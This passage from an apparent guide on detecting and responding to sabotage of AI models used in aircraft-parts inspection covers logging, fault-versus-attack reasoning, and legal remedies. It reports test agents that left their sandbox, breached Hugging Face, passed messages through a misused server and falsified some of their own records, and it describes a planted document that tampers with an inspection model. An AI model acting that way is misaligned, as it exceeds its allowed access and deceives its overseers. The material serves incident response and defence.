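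The arithmetic used for other safeguards also applies to running a model locally. If the best open model catches 90% of defective brackets instead of 95%, it lets through ten more defective parts every year. A 60-day sabotage of the hosted model lets through 15.6 more, so the local model lets through fewer on average only if such sabotage happens in at least about two years out of three. With weekly testing, the hosted model would let through fewer even if somebody sabotaged it once every year. The manufacturer might still prefer the local model for military work, where a supplier's withdrawal or a government's order could stop production.

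Most uses that matter will probably fall in the second row, and the manufacturer can introduce them in stages. For the first few months, it can record the model's requests without acting on them, while inspectors work from the fixed rules. It can then let the model add checks on less critical brackets, and later on the rest. Governments recommend a similar approach for AI agents. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* describes advice from May 2026 to start with lower-risk tasks, and Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that a person should still approve high-impact actions.

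Before each stage, the manufacturer should write down which test results would make it stop and who has the authority to switch the model off. It should also decide again whenever the supplier changes the model or gets a new owner, or when engineers change the fixed rules, because the figure of 160 parts may no longer hold.

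## Responding to suspected sabotage

After its tests set off an alarm, the aircraft-parts manufacturer may need weeks to find the cause. The first steps are the same whether the cause is an update, a fault or sabotage by a rival, so the engineers should start on them before they have a theory.

1. Move critical decisions to the fallback. The engineers find the last test that the model passed and hold every part it has cleared since then. At 160 reports a day, a gap of five working days means sorting 800 reports again. If some of those parts have already left, the quality manager decides whether to warn customers.
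2. Preserve the requests and answers before anyone restarts or updates the software. Staff switch off automatic deletion, copy the logs, record the hash of each copy and note who handles it. They also ask the supplier and any router operator, in writing, to keep their own logs.
3. Repeat the failed test several times by another route.
4. Ask the supplier for its record of every change between the last good test and the first bad one, including changes it considers routine. The request should list the identifiers of the wrong answers, so that the supplier can trace which machines produced them.
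5. Compare with other customers of the same model. The manufacturer can ask whether their answers changed in the same week, without naming a suspect it might later have to apologise to.
6. Restore the system from a known good state. That means approved files, new access keys and, if the supplier still offers it, the earlier model version. The model's answers count again only after it has passed the reserve set of inspection reports.

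The third step often narrows the search most:

| Result of the repeated test | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Wrong through the router, right directly from the supplier | The router |
| Wrong on the usual account, right on a new one | Instructions attached to the account, or the machines that serve it |
| Right without the retrieved documents | The documents |
| Wrong by every route | The supplier or the model's developer |
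| Right by every route | Chance, a fault that has passed, or an attacker who has stopped |

A firm under pressure to resume work may restore a system before it understands what went wrong. In early July 2026, OpenAI repaired an internal server that its own test agents had misused. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were misusing the server again. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the people leading the response had not understood that the agents were using the server to communicate with each other.

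### Records to keep beforehand

None of this works without records from before the alarm. For each inspection report, the manufacturer should keep:

- the full request as its software sent it, including the instructions, the retrieved documents and the settings
- the full response as it arrived, with the supplier's identifiers
- the time, the account, the network address and the version of the manufacturer's own software
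- the verdict, and what then happened to the part.

A year's 40,000 reports, at 50 kilobytes each, take up about two gigabytes, so cost is not a good reason to discard them. The manufacturer also needs its old test results and every change notice from the supplier.

The inspection software should be able to add to these records but not edit them. A rival's lawyers may suggest that the manufacturer altered its own logs to win a case. If the manufacturer sends a hash of each day's log file to an outside law firm, it can later show that the file has not changed since then.

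The manufacturer also needs a way to read the logs quickly. When Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, investigated its own break-in in July 2026, it first tried to analyze the logs with leading hosted models. The suppliers' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, and advises others to have such a model ready. The manufacturer has another reason to do this, because it should not send its evidence to a supplier it is investigating.

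### Anthropic's three bugs as seen by a customer

The faults that degraded Claude in the summer of 2025 would have been hard for a customer to tell from an attack.

| Cause | Effect on answers | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Lower quality | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September and reached all servers by 16 September |
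| Wrong settings on some servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September |
| A hidden flaw in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips | The likeliest next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

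The first bug affected some users much more than others, because once a customer's request had reached a wrong server, later ones in the exchange tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool in this period had at least one message misrouted. The misrouted share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A manufacturer that compared Anthropic's endpoint with Amazon's might have found a clear difference between two sellers of the same model and suspected one of them.

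The third bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as which operations had run beforehand. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, as might also happen if a saboteur tampered with only some of the answers.

Anthropic blames several weaknesses in its own checks, as well as Claude's tendency to recover from small mistakes. Its evaluations gave noisy results. Its privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported, so they often could not see the bad answers. The symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change that day in how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers. That change had sent many more requests to the wrong servers.

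A customer with good records could have helped by sending Anthropic the exact requests that failed, but would still have learned the cause slowly. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of public status updates, did not list Opus 3 among the affected models until 12 September, about 18 days after the flawed code went live. The full explanation followed on 17 September. Until then, the best outside evidence of a fault rather than sabotage was that many unrelated customers were complaining and nobody obviously gained from the errors.

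### Evidence of intent

Since faults are common and confirmed sabotage is rare, the manufacturer should require more than one suspicious detail before it accuses anyone. Suppose that faults cause 100 alarms for every one that sabotage causes. This time the wrong verdicts cluster on the brackets that a rival also wants to sell. If such a cluster appears in 40% of sabotage cases and 2% of faults, then:

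odds of sabotage to fault = (1 × 0.40) : (100 × 0.02) = 1 : 5

Sabotage now has a probability of about 17%, so a fault is still more likely. Perhaps those brackets have a new report form that confuses the model. Suppose the supplier's change record then shows that one employee altered the instructions for this customer alone, without the usual approval. If that happens in half of sabotage cases and 1% of faults, the odds of sabotage rise to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. All these figures are invented, and the second step assumes that the two clues are independent, but the example shows why a good change record helps an investigator more than another thousand test answers.

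A change that takes effect only under certain conditions is especially strong evidence of sabotage. An accident can make a model worse at reading reports, but it's unlikely to make the model clear parts from one metal supplier and still behave properly during tests. Payments or messages between the employee and the rival would be even stronger evidence, though usually only the police or a court can obtain them.

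Other clues deserve less weight. A rival benefits from almost anything that goes wrong at the manufacturer, so the benefit alone is weak evidence of sabotage. Deleted logs are suspicious, but people also delete them to hide honest mistakes. Even when someone admits to the act, their purpose may remain unclear, as the dispute between Railway and Primcloud showed.

### Who attacked Hugging Face?

The intrusion at Hugging Face is a rare case in which the victim, the source and outside investigators all published their findings. Hugging Face's security software, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise, detected the intrusion. The company went to the police, then disclosed the break-in publicly on 16 July 2026. By then it knew that an AI agent had carried out thousands of actions, but not who had launched the agent or which model it ran on.

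The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether any of OpenAI's data were affected. It didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems started a separate investigation, which found some Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two because the intruder had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story.

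Hugging Face's records also contained the name of one of OpenAI's servers and an account on a third company's service that OpenAI's agents had used for storage. Any one of these matches could be misleading, since attackers share stolen credentials and can work from somebody else's server. But together they left little doubt about the link, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

A group of OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems while taking an internal test of hacking skill, and no competitor had planned an attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that "no human directed" the actions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

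OpenAI could have recognised the problem earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. On 27 June, for instance, staff traced an alert to the same test and advised against stopping it, saying there was no need.

#### Were any models altered?

For firms that download models from Hugging Face, the more pressing question was whether the intruder had changed them. On 16 July Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and had verified its published software as clean, but it did not explain how it verified the software.

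Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, partly from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used, and matched them with Hugging Face's own records. They concluded that the agents had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

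OpenAI's report adds that the agents modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They proposed merging the change into the main code, but it was never released. The agents therefore had enough access to attempt the kind of tampering the manufacturer fears.

The reconstruction is good evidence that they did not tamper with public models, but it covers only the actions the investigators could recover. A manufacturer that downloaded a model during those days could have checked the file's hash itself.

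#### Knowing who without knowing why

The investigators disagreed about the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many already had the required answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject them.

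METR probably has the better explanation, because Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning when it wrote its account. But METR's investigators relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the records METR examined, although only on a small scale. Investigators who rely on an agent's own log should compare it with records the agent couldn't edit.

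Attribution took four days from the public notice and depended on OpenAI's willingness to exchange information. A rival that had attacked on purpose would not have called to have the stolen credentials cancelled. Hugging Face would then have known the server name and the storage account, but not what happened on the attacker's side.

### What the manufacturer can claim from a rival

If the manufacturer has strong evidence that a rival was responsible, American law offers four main kinds of claim, and most other countries have rough equivalents. The details vary enough that the manufacturer needs a lawyer before it sends a letter accusing the rival.

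| Claim | What the manufacturer has to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computer misuse | Somebody acting for the rival intentionally entered a computer without permission, or sent it something intended to cause damage; usually also at least $5,000 of qualifying loss within a year | Tying the act to the rival |
| Trade secrets | The information was secret and valuable, the manufacturer took reasonable steps to protect it, and the rival improperly acquired, disclosed or used it | Sabotage alone takes no secret |
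| Unfair competition | For false advertising, a false or misleading claim in commercial promotion that mattered to buyers and cost the manufacturer business; for interference with a contract, that the rival knew of the contract and deliberately disrupted it by wrongful means | Showing that the lost business resulted from the rival's act |
| Contract | A binding promise, a breach and a resulting loss, usually without any need to show intent | The rival has rarely promised the manufacturer anything |

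A computer misuse claim fits best when somebody has altered a model. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The manufacturer can sue even if the computer belongs to its supplier, as long as the manufacturer itself suffered damage or loss. It generally has two years to sue from the act or from discovering the damage. The costs of investigating and repairing a system count as loss. A lost contract or a recall may not, because the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the statute's definition of loss focuses on technological harm.

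That decision also complicates a case against a bribed employee. The court held that a person who is entitled to obtain information does not exceed authorised access merely by using it for a bad purpose. A separate provision on intentional damage may still apply to an employee who changes a model.

A trade secrets claim is useful if the rival copied confidential material while preparing the attack, such as the private test reports or the rules for second checks. The manufacturer would have to show that it had restricted access to that material. A contract claim is more useful against the supplier or router operator that let the attacker in, subject to any limit on liability in the agreement.

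If the manufacturer knows only an account name, it can sometimes sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a cloud company to identify the account holder. It should not search the rival's machines itself, because entering them without permission could also be computer misuse and would give the rival a counterclaim.

### Planted documents and autonomous agents

The law is less clear about the false technical note that raised the crack limit from 0.3 to 0.8 millimetres. The manufacturer's own software fetched the note, so the rival never entered the manufacturer's computer. The American statute also covers intentionally causing damage by sending "information, code, or command", and a hidden instruction to clear a part might count as a command. A false number is a harder case, because the software worked as designed but relied on a bad source.

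False-advertising law, by contrast, deals with false claims, so it may cover the number if the note counts as commercial promotion. It fits the hidden instruction less well, because the instruction contains no claim about a product and no human buyer was supposed to read it. The manufacturer would have a stronger case against a rival that invented a recall of the manufacturer's brackets, because that is an ordinary false statement about a competitor.

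When autonomous agents break into computers, the legal difficulty is intent. Schneier asked why American prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the computer misuse law, and compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. A jury convicted the worm's author, Robert Morris, and an appeals court ruled in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter other people's computers but not that he meant to harm them. The comparison is of limited help because Morris designed his program to enter those computers, whereas OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test.

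A rival could tell an agent to win the bracket contract without specifying how, which would make intent harder to prove. Under British law, recklessness about the damage is enough for the offence of impairing a computer, but the person responsible must still know that the act is unauthorised. A negligence claim would not require proof of intent, but courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence. The manufacturer's lawyers should ask early for a court order that the rival preserve its agents' instructions and logs, because an instruction to interfere with the inspections would be much better evidence of intent than anything the agent did afterwards.
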